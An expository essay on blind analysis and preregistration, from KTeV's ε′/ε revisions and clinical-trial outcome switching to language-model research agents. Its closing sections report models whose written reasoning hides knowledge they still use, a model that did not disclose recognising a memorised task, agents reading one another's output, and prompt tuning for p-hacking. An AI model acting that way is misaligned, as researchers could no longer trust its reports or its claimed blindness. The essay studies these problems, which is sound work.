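KTeV, the first experiment to use a hidden offset, later had to revise its blind result by more than the systematic error. In 1999 it announced a value for ε′/ε of 28.0 ± 3.0 (statistical) ± 2.8 (systematic), in units of $10^{-4}$. Alavi-Harati, Albuquerque and colleagues noted in *Observation of Direct CP Violation in $K_{S,L} \to \pi\pi$ Decays* that most recent theoretical estimates were near or below 10.

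That result used 23% of the data from KTeV's 1996–97 run. In 2003 the collaboration published a result from the whole run, along with a reanalysis of the original sample that gave 23.2. Because both analyses used the same sample, statistical scatter cannot explain much of the drop. The drop of 4.8 was 1.7 times the systematic error KTeV had claimed in 1999.

*Measurements of Direct CP Violation, CPT Symmetry, and Other Parameters* lists ten causes. The largest, −1.7, came mainly from an error in the formula for how kaons scatter in the regenerator, a block of material that KTeV used to produce short-lived kaons. Another −1.1 came from a chance difference between the old and new sets of simulated events. The paper describes the remaining changes as improvements, such as better simulations of the equipment.

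| | ε′/ε, in units of $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|
| E731, an earlier Fermilab experiment | 7.4 ± 5.9 |
| NA31, an earlier CERN experiment | 23 ± 6.5 |
| KTeV, 1999, blind | 28.0 ± 4.1 |
| KTeV, 2003, same sample reanalysed | 23.2 ± 4.4 |
| KTeV, 2003, whole 1996–97 run | 20.7 ± 2.8 |
| KTeV, 2010, all data | 19.2 ± 2.1 |
| NA48, CERN, 2002 | 14.7 ± 2.2 |

The 2010 value comes from *Precise Measurements of Direct CP Violation, CPT Symmetry, and Other Parameters* (Abouzaid, Arenton and colleagues, 2010). Every revision lowered KTeV's result, moving it towards theorists' expectations and the value found by the rival experiment NA48.

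Eight of the ten changes in 2003 lowered the result, which could look suspicious. If each change had been equally likely to raise or lower it, at least eight would have lowered it only about 5% of the time. But a measurement that comes out too high is probably too high partly because of its own faults, so fixing them should lower it. NA48's result suggests that 28 was too high. KTeV would also have gone back over its methods even if the first answer had been 10, because it still had three quarters of its data to analyse.

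KTeV's first result differed from E731's by 2.9 standard deviations, and the surprise led people to re-examine the E731 result. *Epsilon-prime / epsilon Results from KTeV* mentions a study that found no error in E731 large enough to explain the difference.

### Why corrections lean towards the expected answer

Klein and Roodman quote Richard Feynman on the physicists who measured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan. When they got a number well above Millikan's, they looked for a reason why it might be wrong, but they "didn't look so hard" when the number was close to his. Even if each correction they made was sound, the published values would still have been biased.

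Suppose everyone expects a quantity to be 10 and it is really 12. Many teams measure it, and each makes one mistake, which is equally likely to add 2 or subtract 2. Half the teams get 14 and half get 10, so the average is 12, which is right. The teams with 14 are surprised, search for the mistake, find it and publish 12. The teams with 10 see nothing odd and publish 10. The average published value is now 11, which is less accurate than if no team had corrected its mistake, even though every correction was right.

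Teams can avoid this bias by making the amount of checking independent of the answer. If every team runs the same checks and these catch half of the mistakes on each side, a quarter of the teams publish 14, half publish 12 and a quarter publish 10, so the average is 12 again. A list of checks written before unblinding therefore does more good than a promise to be careful afterwards. For example, the Hyper Suprime-Cam team decided in advance to flag any change of analysis set-up that moved $S_8$ by more than half a standard deviation, according to a companion paper also titled *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023).

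Teams can also announce late changes before they see the answer. When the analysts of an earlier Kilo-Degree Survey dataset were ready to unblind, they still wanted to make some minor adjustments, but planned to make them after unblinding to save time. They first told the outsider who held the key what the adjustments would be. *KiDS+VIKING-450* (2018) says that these had no effect on the results.

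The same team had caught two serious errors while still blind. All three versions of its catalogue gave a universe with very little matter ($\Omega_m$ of about 0.15) and extremely strong clumping ($\sigma_8$ of about 1.1). No version was believable, so the team searched its code and found the mistakes. Because the values led the team to the errors, Harrison goes too far in arguing that the value of a measurement contains no information about its correctness and that knowing it is of no use to the analyst. Blinding also had not removed the asymmetry entirely, since errors that produced a plausible universe in all three versions would not have prompted the same search.

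*The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) says that the current generation of lensing surveys made few or no changes to their analyses after unblinding. This could be because the teams checked their work thoroughly beforehand, or because they stopped looking for errors once they had a result they could publish.

### Golub's case against blinding

Golub's *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blinding has little place in physics. He takes nearly all his evidence from Klein and Roodman's own review, which he reads as a list of admissions.

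Golub first objects that the problem may not exist. Klein and Roodman had found that old measurements agreed better with earlier averages than with modern values. Golub replies that the accepted values jumped when accuracy improved sharply, which suggests a change of technique rather than bias in the earlier measurements. He is right that the comparison doesn't prove bias, and Klein and Roodman say so too. But he also accepts the historian Peter Galison's examples of physicists who decided when to stop looking for errors partly by comparing their result with known values, and he writes that blind analysis "would evidently help" in such cases. The remaining dispute is whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

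Golub thinks blinding makes it harder to find systematic errors and to notice anything unexpected. He cites a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose group was looking for pions that decay directly into an electron. A pion usually decays into a muon within nanoseconds, and the muon takes about two microseconds to produce an electron, so an electron from a direct decay arrives early (Science 2.0). An earlier experiment had set an upper limit of about one in a million on direct decays, so Richter's group concentrated on reducing background. Then Richter heard that CERN had seen direct decays at a rate of about one in ten thousand. He switched to looking at the early electrons, and the signal was "right there".

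Golub presents this as a case where blinding got in the way, but Richter doesn't say that his group had hidden anything from itself. He says the group concentrated on background because of a previous result, so the story is at least as much a warning about expectations as about blinding. A closed box could certainly have the same effect. To guard against this, Klein and Roodman suggest opening a sample of the data early. One percent of Richter's data would have contained as many direct decays as the old limit allowed in the whole set.

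A small sample would not reveal every fault, and Golub's point about systematic errors is persuasive. For example, a closed box would have hidden the noise that appeared inside CDMSlite's signal region. Benesch (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, forwarded Golub's paper to the MOLLER experiment's mailing list and suggested leaving the first run, or its first ten percent, unblinded so that the physicists could study systematic errors more easily. That would keep most of the protection of blinding if they left the unblinded data out of the final result.

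Golub also notes that KTeV had to remove its secret sign early to evaluate its systematic errors, and concludes that "overzealous" blinding was incompatible with evaluating them properly. This is a fair criticism of the sign, but KTeV kept the secret constant, so it could study the errors without knowing the answer. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible for this reason. They also concede another of Golub's points, that perhaps no blind method works when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time, which is also where they consider bias most dangerous.

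One objection to blinding is that it leads physicists to publish known errors. Golub quotes Klein and Roodman's statement that there is no reason to publish an analysis known to be wrong, then says that the Irvine group appears to have done so. But Klein and Roodman describe the later changes as "improvements", which may mean only that the original result had a larger uncertainty than necessary, not that it was wrong. The objection would be valid against a team that found a real bug and published the uncorrected number without comment. Blind analysis doesn't require this, and a team can avoid it by reporting both values.

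Golub then argues that preconceptions come back when the box is opened. Klein and Roodman discuss a box with more events than the background predicts, where the events look nothing like the expected signal. To Golub, the word "expected" shows that physicists still have preconceptions. They do, but blinding only requires them to state their expectations before they see the events. If the plan specifies that a real signal must have a certain energy, rejecting an event for having the wrong energy follows the plan, but rejecting it for looking odd does not. Some experiments leave even less to judgement by using a fit to calculate how well each event matches signal and background. Golub's objection holds when the plan doesn't describe the signal, or when physicists find a kind of event nobody had thought of. Klein and Roodman admit that judging single events afterwards is "fraught with difficulty".

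Finally, Golub points to medicine, where double blinding failed to stop determined experimenters and preregistration became necessary as well. He says physicists can instead follow his mentor, Professor Zacharias, who often said that experimental physics was all about character. Character is a good defence against cheating but a much weaker one against a bias that people don't know they have, which is what Dunnington was guarding against when he hid his angle. Golub himself quotes Feynman's warning that you are the easiest person to fool.

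Blinding depends partly on character, because most of these schemes would fail if people chose to peek, and outsiders rarely find out when a scheme breaks down. The UNIONS papers report that their main authors accidentally saw the results in the last stages of the project, before the official unblinding, and that this did not influence any analysis choice. Readers have to take the authors' word for that, but they can check the written procedure, which called for the team to draft three versions of the results section and choose one at unblinding.

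## Registered plans that nobody enforces: outcome switching in clinical trials

A written plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Medical researchers have publicly registered such plans for more than twenty years, so there is plenty of evidence on how often anyone makes that comparison.

Researchers register a clinical trial by describing it in a public database before they enrol the first patient. Two large registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication, and thousands of journals now claim to follow that rule. A full entry includes the treatment, the planned number of patients and the outcomes, which are the measurements researchers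 will use to judge the treatment. The primary outcome is the main test of whether the treatment worked, and the others are secondary.

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see what the researchers originally planned. But a registry can't control what they publish. A team can register deaths within a year as its primary outcome and then report hospital visits within six months. This is outcome switching if the paper doesn't disclose the change. The same review combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of papers differ from the plan in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Many of those studies did not record whether the papers disclosed the change.

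Outcome switching matters because trials measure many outcomes. Choosing among a dozen of them raises the chance of a false positive, just as choosing among a dozen analyses does, but a reader who sees only the outcome that reached significance will think the chance was 5%.

### The COMPare project

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any change made after the trial began.

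For each of the 67 trials, a researcher looked for a protocol, the trial's detailed plan, dated before the trial began. If none was public, the researcher used the registry entry from before the trial began. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome. A second researcher checked the work and a senior colleague repeated it. If the authors had declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

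| | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| NEJM | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
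| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The plans contained 97 primary outcomes and 818 secondary ones. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Authors also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. The figures for the *BMJ* and *Annals* come from very few trials, but the journals with larger samples also had many discrepancies. NEJM trials did best on primary outcomes but left out more than half of their secondary ones.

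The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, without speculating about motives. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), with a median delay of 99 days. *Annals* and the *BMJ* put theirs online at once. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to respond to a paper, but it took 150 days on average to print the 16 letters it accepted. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction of its outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

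A single missing secondary outcome could be enough for a trial to need a letter, so these numbers do not mean that 87% of the papers misled readers about the treatment. COMPare counted discrepancies and did not judge whether they made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found eight studies of that question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials.

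### What editors and authors said in reply

The editors of *Annals* objected that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, because planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. They wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agree that changes can be legitimate, but they complained that the researchers had not told readers about them.

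*Annals* also argued that COMPare had used the wrong document, because registry entries are often vague or out of date and the protocol is more reliable. COMPare had preferred protocols, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started, and none of the five in *Annals* did. *Annals* had told readers they could request the protocol for one of those five trials. When COMPare did, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* later corrected its statement and began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

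A later protocol is a poor substitute for the original, because the researchers may have amended it after seeing some of the data. The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a good answer to this concern. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also titled *COMPare*, quote their reply that they had fixed their outcomes and analysis plan before unblinding. If so, they could not have chosen outcomes by looking at the difference between the drugs, which is the protection physicists want from a closed box. CONSORT still requires authors to declare any change made after the trial starts, and without such a declaration readers cannot tell when the change happened. PATHWAY-2's ClinicalTrials.gov entries from February and July 2015 listed different outcomes, and neither list matched the June protocol, which matters because authors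 with three lists can pick whichever suits their results.

Another team thought it unfair to count one questionnaire, given on several dates, as several outcomes. That trial accounted for 21 of the 25 new outcomes COMPare counted across the three *BMJ* trials. COMPare was right to check dates, because researchers who choose the date after seeing the results can produce a false positive. But its count of undeclared outcomes is higher than the number of new things the researchers decided to measure.

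Editors and authors blamed a lack of space. One team said the word limit had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper included 16 outcomes that were not in the plan. NEJM replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and protocol, a comparison that had taken the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial.

NEJM also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six, and say that in one case the editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. This is the COMPare team's own account of the dispute, but the team published all its coding sheets for others to check and knows of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

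Only eight of the 58 trial teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three teams said they should have updated the registry to match what they reported, which would have made the switch harder to notice.

### Seventeen of 30, then two of 25

Registration could make researchers more careful even if nobody enforces the plans. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

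Registration could have caused the drop by preventing researchers from switching primary outcomes. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in about half the trials, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

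But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments probably do not explain the drop.

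The type of primary outcome also changed. In ten of the 17 early successes, it was a measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing a death or a heart attack. Only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure as the primary outcome.

The timing is also a problem, because the comparison divides trials at the year 2000 and the journal editors' rule came five years later. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably registered when they were already under way. Kaplan and Irvin say their data cannot establish the cause. A stronger test would randomly assign trials from the same years to register or not, then compare the two groups. Nobody is likely to run it now, because the leading journals would refuse to publish the unregistered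 trials.

### Preregistered studies in psychology

Psychologists have had similar trouble keeping to their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The journal awarded the badge without reviewing the plans. The 23 articles had 38 plans, but Claesen and colleagues had to set aside 11. They could not tell which document was the final plan for four of these, and the other seven lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

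Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 contained at least one undisclosed deviation. Undisclosed deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12). Some authors explained that journal reviewers had suggested the changes. Others had left out steps they considered routine, such as removing duplicate internet addresses from an online survey.

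Claesen and colleagues did not judge how much each deviation mattered, and their sample comes from one journal's first years with preregistration. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so researchers who wrote precise plans were more likely to be counted as deviating from them.

Later studies suggest that the problem continued after those first years. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a paper on sports science, cites an examination of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% omitted a registered hypothesis and 57% added an unregistered one. More than two-thirds of the preregistered sports-science articles also contained unregistered hypotheses. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the sampled manuscripts either followed the plan or disclosed every deviation. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of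 severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) cites a deviation rate of 84% among 92 neuroscience articles, a figure that includes disclosed deviations.

Authors may not disclose deviations from their plans because they expect disclosure to count against them. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, 45% of those who had never preregistered a study worried that they would lose credibility if they deviated from a plan. About 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them.

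It is unclear whether ordinary preregistration reduces false positives. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons that found fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in others (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but its own comparison found no such difference. Both of the earlier comparisons included registered reports, a stricter format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. *Preregistration in practice* also cites a study that found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers who choose registered reports may test riskier ideas, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

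### The missing comparison

Journals could catch outcome switching during peer review, when they can still ask for changes. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 researchers who had recently reviewed a paper on a clinical trial. Only 34% had looked at the registry. The others most often said that the manuscript gave no registration number or that they had no time, and 13 assumed the journal had already checked. Respondents disagreed about who should compare the registry with the manuscript, with 31% choosing the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer.

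Reviewers in other fields seem to check even less often. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examined the published review histories of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals. For 14% of the articles, an editor or reviewer reported opening the preregistration, and for 10%, someone commented on how it compared with the manuscript. Some reviewers may have checked without mentioning it.

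Giving reviewers the registered details may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial at medical journals that found no effect from doing this. *Discrepancy review* (2022) tested a different arrangement, in which a reviewer's only task was to compare the registration with the manuscript. Authors addressed most of the reviewers' comments on the 21 manuscripts. Without a comparison group, the test shows that the arrangement is feasible for journals but not how much switching it prevents. Software such as *RegCheck* (2026) may make the comparison quicker.

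The researchers in the trials COMPare examined had written plans, and the public could read at least the registry entries. The failure came between planning and publication. *JAMA*'s editors told COMPare that they carefully check manuscripts against protocols, but 11 of the journal's 13 trials still had undeclared discrepancies, which the editors either missed or allowed. An editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors report the planned outcomes or explain the changes, but COMPare could only write letters after publication. Of the 58 papers, 57 kept their outcomes as printed.

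## Committing to a plan for data already seen

A clinical trial produces no data until patients enrol, so a registration dated before then shows that nobody chose the outcomes by looking at the results. Many researchers work with data that already exist, such as health records, censuses and cohort studies, which follow the same people for years. When they register a plan, the time stamp shows only that the plan is older than the paper. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) describes the worst case, in which a researcher runs several analyses, picks one with a notable result and then registers a plan for it. Comparing the plan with the paper, as COMPare did for clinical trials, would not reveal this, because the two would match.

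An honest researcher can run into trouble too. Suppose she reads that screen time goes with low mood in a certain cohort. The link is a fluke, 2.5 standard errors from zero. She registers a plan to test whether screen time also goes with poor sleep in the same cohort, and she has never looked at the sleep data. But mood and sleep have a correlation of 0.7 in these people. If screen time has no real link with either, her test statistic $z$ follows a bell curve with a mean of $0.7 \times 2.5 = 1.75$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.7^2} = 0.71$. The chance of a significant result in the same direction is

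$$P(z > 1.96) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.96 - 1.75}{0.71}\right) \approx 0.38$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without the fluke to guide her it would have been 2.5%.

### How much an analyst can already know

| Situation | What the analyst may know | What a dated plan shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has collected the data | Nothing about these data | The results did not shape the plan |
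| The data exist, but the analyst has not opened them | Whatever colleagues have mentioned | The same, if someone can confirm that the file stayed closed |
| The analyst has opened the file for other variables | Which answers are missing, how the predictors relate, perhaps hints about the outcome | Less, the more closely those variables track the outcome |
| The analyst has read papers that use the data | Published results for this outcome or related ones | Little, if the papers bear on the question |
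| The analyst has already analysed the outcome | The answer | Only that later changes to the plan will be visible |

These situations overlap. A researcher may know a dataset's main result from a headline without ever opening the file, or may have used the dataset for years and know nothing about one of its variables. Mroczek (2019), in *Challenges in Pre-Registration and Applying Open Science Principles*, suggests that researchers disclose their prior knowledge on a scale from "never worked with these data" to having published several papers on them. A position on this scale is easy to report, but it measures experience with the dataset better than knowledge of the answer to a particular question.

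### Remedies for human analysts

The easiest remedy is for researchers to declare what they already know about the data, and van den Akker and others offer a registration template for this. Baldwin and colleagues would also like the organisation that holds the data to log who took out which variables and when, so that researchers can link to the log in their registration. Without a log, researchers have to certify their own access, and readers have to trust that they are honest and remember every project. Even a log would miss what someone learned from a conference talk or a paper they read years ago. Declaring prior knowledge also doesn't remove the bias; it only helps readers decide how far to trust the result.

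With a holdout, an independent data manager splits the records at random, gives the researcher one part to explore, perhaps 35% of them, and withholds the rest until she has registered a plan for testing it. Testing fewer records reduces statistical power. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in all the records has about a 62% chance in the remaining 65%. The method assumes that she hasn't read papers that used the whole dataset, because their results include the holdout. Both parts share any peculiarity of the sample, such as who agreed to take part, so Baldwin and colleagues still recommend repeating the test in a separate sample.

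*Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes that a data custodian release the data in two stages. The researcher uses an initial subset to write an analysis script, and she receives the full dataset only after putting the script in a public registry. STAR's physicists followed a similar sequence. This approach depends much less on the researcher's restraint, but it assumes that she has no other copy of the data, which is doubtful if her department has used the same cohort for years. The final test should leave out the initial subset. If a subset with 35% of the records contained a fluke of 2.5 standard errors, a test on all the records would be significant in the same direction about 28% of the time.

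Researchers often have a good reason to look at data before committing to a plan. Half the answers to a question may be missing, or two predictors may measure nearly the same thing. Baldwin and colleagues suggest shuffling the values within each variable, which preserves their distribution and the number of gaps but destroys the links between variables, including any overlap between predictors. A custodian can instead release everything except the outcome, but then a predictor that closely tracks the outcome can reveal the result. A compromise is to release the real predictors with a shuffled outcome.

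Synthetic data need more care because researchers also use them to share confidential records. A good synthetic dataset for that purpose preserves the associations between variables, which may include the one the analyst isn't supposed to know. For blinding, whoever makes the dataset has to deliberately break the link with the outcome.

In a cohort study, researchers can also register a plan before the next wave of interviews with the same people. The time stamp then shows that the plan came before the data, as it would in a trial. But people's answers don't change much between interviews. If the predictor stays the same and the outcome has a correlation of 0.7 between waves, a fluke of 2.5 standard errors in one wave leads to a significant result in the next about 38% of the time, as in the sleep example. Using new participants would avoid this problem.

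None of this can blind a researcher to an outcome she has already analysed. In that case, Baldwin and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis, in which she runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports all the results. She can no longer pick one result to report, but she still decides which versions are defensible, perhaps knowing what each will show.

There is little evidence on how well these remedies work. In 2022 Baldwin and colleagues were still proposing experiments to test them. One would give a random half of researchers a blinded dataset before they register their plans, then count how often researchers in each group depart from those plans.

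### A model that has already read the paper

Most of these remedies control access to a data file. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including scientific papers, so it may have already learned a published result, and a harness can't remove that by withholding the file.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows works poorly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some about events before the end of the models' training and some about later events. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the models had done this, they should have forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups.

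The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions. These came from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek's Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.136, and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have learned, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

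The models' written reasoning did not reveal the leak. Models trained to reason step by step avoided mentioning later events 98.8% of the time, yet had a larger gap than the other models. Forecasting an election differs from fitting a background, but this result is a reason for caution about checking an agent's blindness by reading its transcript.

Models seem to remember more about work that has been widely discussed. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to recall 14 of 180 papers but could not give a roughly correct effect size for any of them. *ReplicationBench* (2025) had models guess the answers to tasks from astrophysics papers without running code, and they were right less than 9% of the time. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 popular papers and asked what each had done and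 found. Recall was high for papers up to November 2025 and then fell sharply. This test measured recall of a paper's gist, which is easier to remember than a number.

Memory also helps with some tasks more than others. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) asked models to find laws that contained a published formula plus something new. The models recovered the published part in 92% of cases for formulas they readily recalled and in 61% for formulas they rarely recalled. They found the complete law in only 12–13% of cases for both kinds of formula.

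Unlike a researcher, a model can't reliably declare what it already knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised a well-known result, but did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. The model's release date is a better guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using that date as the limit instead of the training cutoff that developers announce, because a model may know about events from months after its stated cutoff. The nearest equivalent to uncollected data is therefore a result that became public after the model's release, provided that the model can't search the web.

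### Why a famous measurement is a weak test

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026), agents repeated known measurements with archived data from CMS and from LEP, an earlier collider at CERN. They were told not to look at the signal region until a person approved unblinding. Eight of the nine numerical results were within two standard deviations of the reference values.

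This is good evidence that the agents can carry out an analysis but poor evidence that they did so blind. A sound blind analysis lands within two standard deviations of the right answer about 95% of the time, and an analysis that drifts towards a remembered answer does so nearly always, so agreement can't distinguish the two. The ninth result is more informative because the width of the Z boson came out 3.4 standard deviations too low, which an agent simply copying the answer would not have reported.

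The Higgs measurement is harder to interpret. The agent was measuring the signal strength, the observed rate of a Higgs decay divided by the predicted rate, so the expected answer was 1. On unblinding, it got 0.34 ± 1.20. It then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the main background with a measurement it had already made but not used in the fit, and the answer became 1.20 ± 1.13. Moreno and colleagues credit the agent with finding and correcting its own mistake, and the second version is probably better. But the agent could have known the answer should be near 1, and if it had got 1.1 the first time, stopping bias might have kept it from looking for a mistake.

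In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat a simulated study for a future collider. The agent matched four published values to within about 2%. They call this "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded" because they told the agent not to use the published values but did not block its access to them. The agent's first instructions even included inspecting a local copy of the published paper.

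An agent can't recall a published answer for a new measurement, but its result is also hard to check. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using simulated data with hidden true values that vary, so an agent that reports the well-known Higgs mass of 125 GeV is wrong when the simulated mass is 115 GeV.

### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. The texts may be years old, but the labels don't exist until a model produces them, and an unreleased model can't have produced any yet. In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers preregister their analysis for a model that hasn't been released, so that the time stamp is again evidence that the plan came before the labels.

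They want to prevent tuning. A researcher who wants to show that a diet works can ask a model to compare people's food diaries from before and after, then reword the prompt or change the settings until the difference is significant. Anyone who reruns the final prompt on the same model may well get the same result, so the finding looks reproducible.

Under their proposal, the researcher tries out prompts on current models and settles on one procedure. She registers the exact prompts and settings, the rule for discarding unusable answers, the statistical test, and which model families will count. She then waits for the first eligible model to come out and runs the registered procedure on it. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, perhaps with a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Otherwise she could find a reason to reject a model that gave an unwelcome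 result.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, and the team assumed that people wrote all of them. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in 100 food diaries had fewer calories, and the second day actually had fewer about half the time. The tests used 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The last two rows of the table come from counting the published results.

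| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a false positive | At least 3% labelled AI | Second day lower in at least 53% |
| False positives that a later model could test | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to recur on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Recurred on the next model | 26% | 27% |
| False positives among all usable results | 12% | 24% |

In the food diaries, a combination that had produced a false positive on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next, so tuning gained the researcher almost nothing. Many of these false positives were probably noise, because a model that guessed at random would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low to detect small manipulations, and a conventional significance test would have required 59%. In the peer reviews, a combination that had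 produced a false positive on one model was about twice as likely as average to produce one on the next, so tuning kept some of its advantage.

They also followed their own advice and registered the test on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced false positives on the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Seven is a small sample, but they couldn't have tuned the combinations to a model that hadn't been released.

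The protection is weaker when successive models resemble each other. For example, giving the model ten peer reviews at a time produced false positives on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released one after another. A researcher who had registered only Anthropic models could have repeated that false result on the next model twice. Within each company's models, the method still blocked at least half of the false positives, but there were very few cases. A researcher could also try to guess which company will release the next model and choose a prompt that works on its current one. Registering several companies makes this harder, and readers can at least see when a registration is limited to one company.

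When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real effect, the next model detected it again about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering a plan would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false positive with at least one combination.

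Both tests used yes-or-no labels on only 100 items, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of task. The method also replaces only the model and keeps the same texts, so a prompt that exploits something misleading in the texts may work on every model. It doesn't help when the outcome is already in a file and the agent only has to analyse it. It also doesn't solve the problem of memory, because a newer model has usually been trained on more text than its predecessor and is more likely to have memorised any answer already in print.

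## What AI agents do when they can see the outcome

Research agents can need blinding even though they have no careers to advance or rival laboratories to worry about. Their instructions may show which answer the user wants, and they usually get the whole dataset at the start, including the outcome. Several experiments in 2026 gave agents this access and recorded how they used it.

### 150 agents and one dataset

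Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, measured how much room for choice an agent has when nobody asks it for a particular answer. They ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy received ten years of trading records for SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The copies worked in isolation because agents in a trial run without isolation had looked at one another's output.

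| What the agents measured | Middle half of the 150 estimates, % change per year |
|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.7 to +1.7 |
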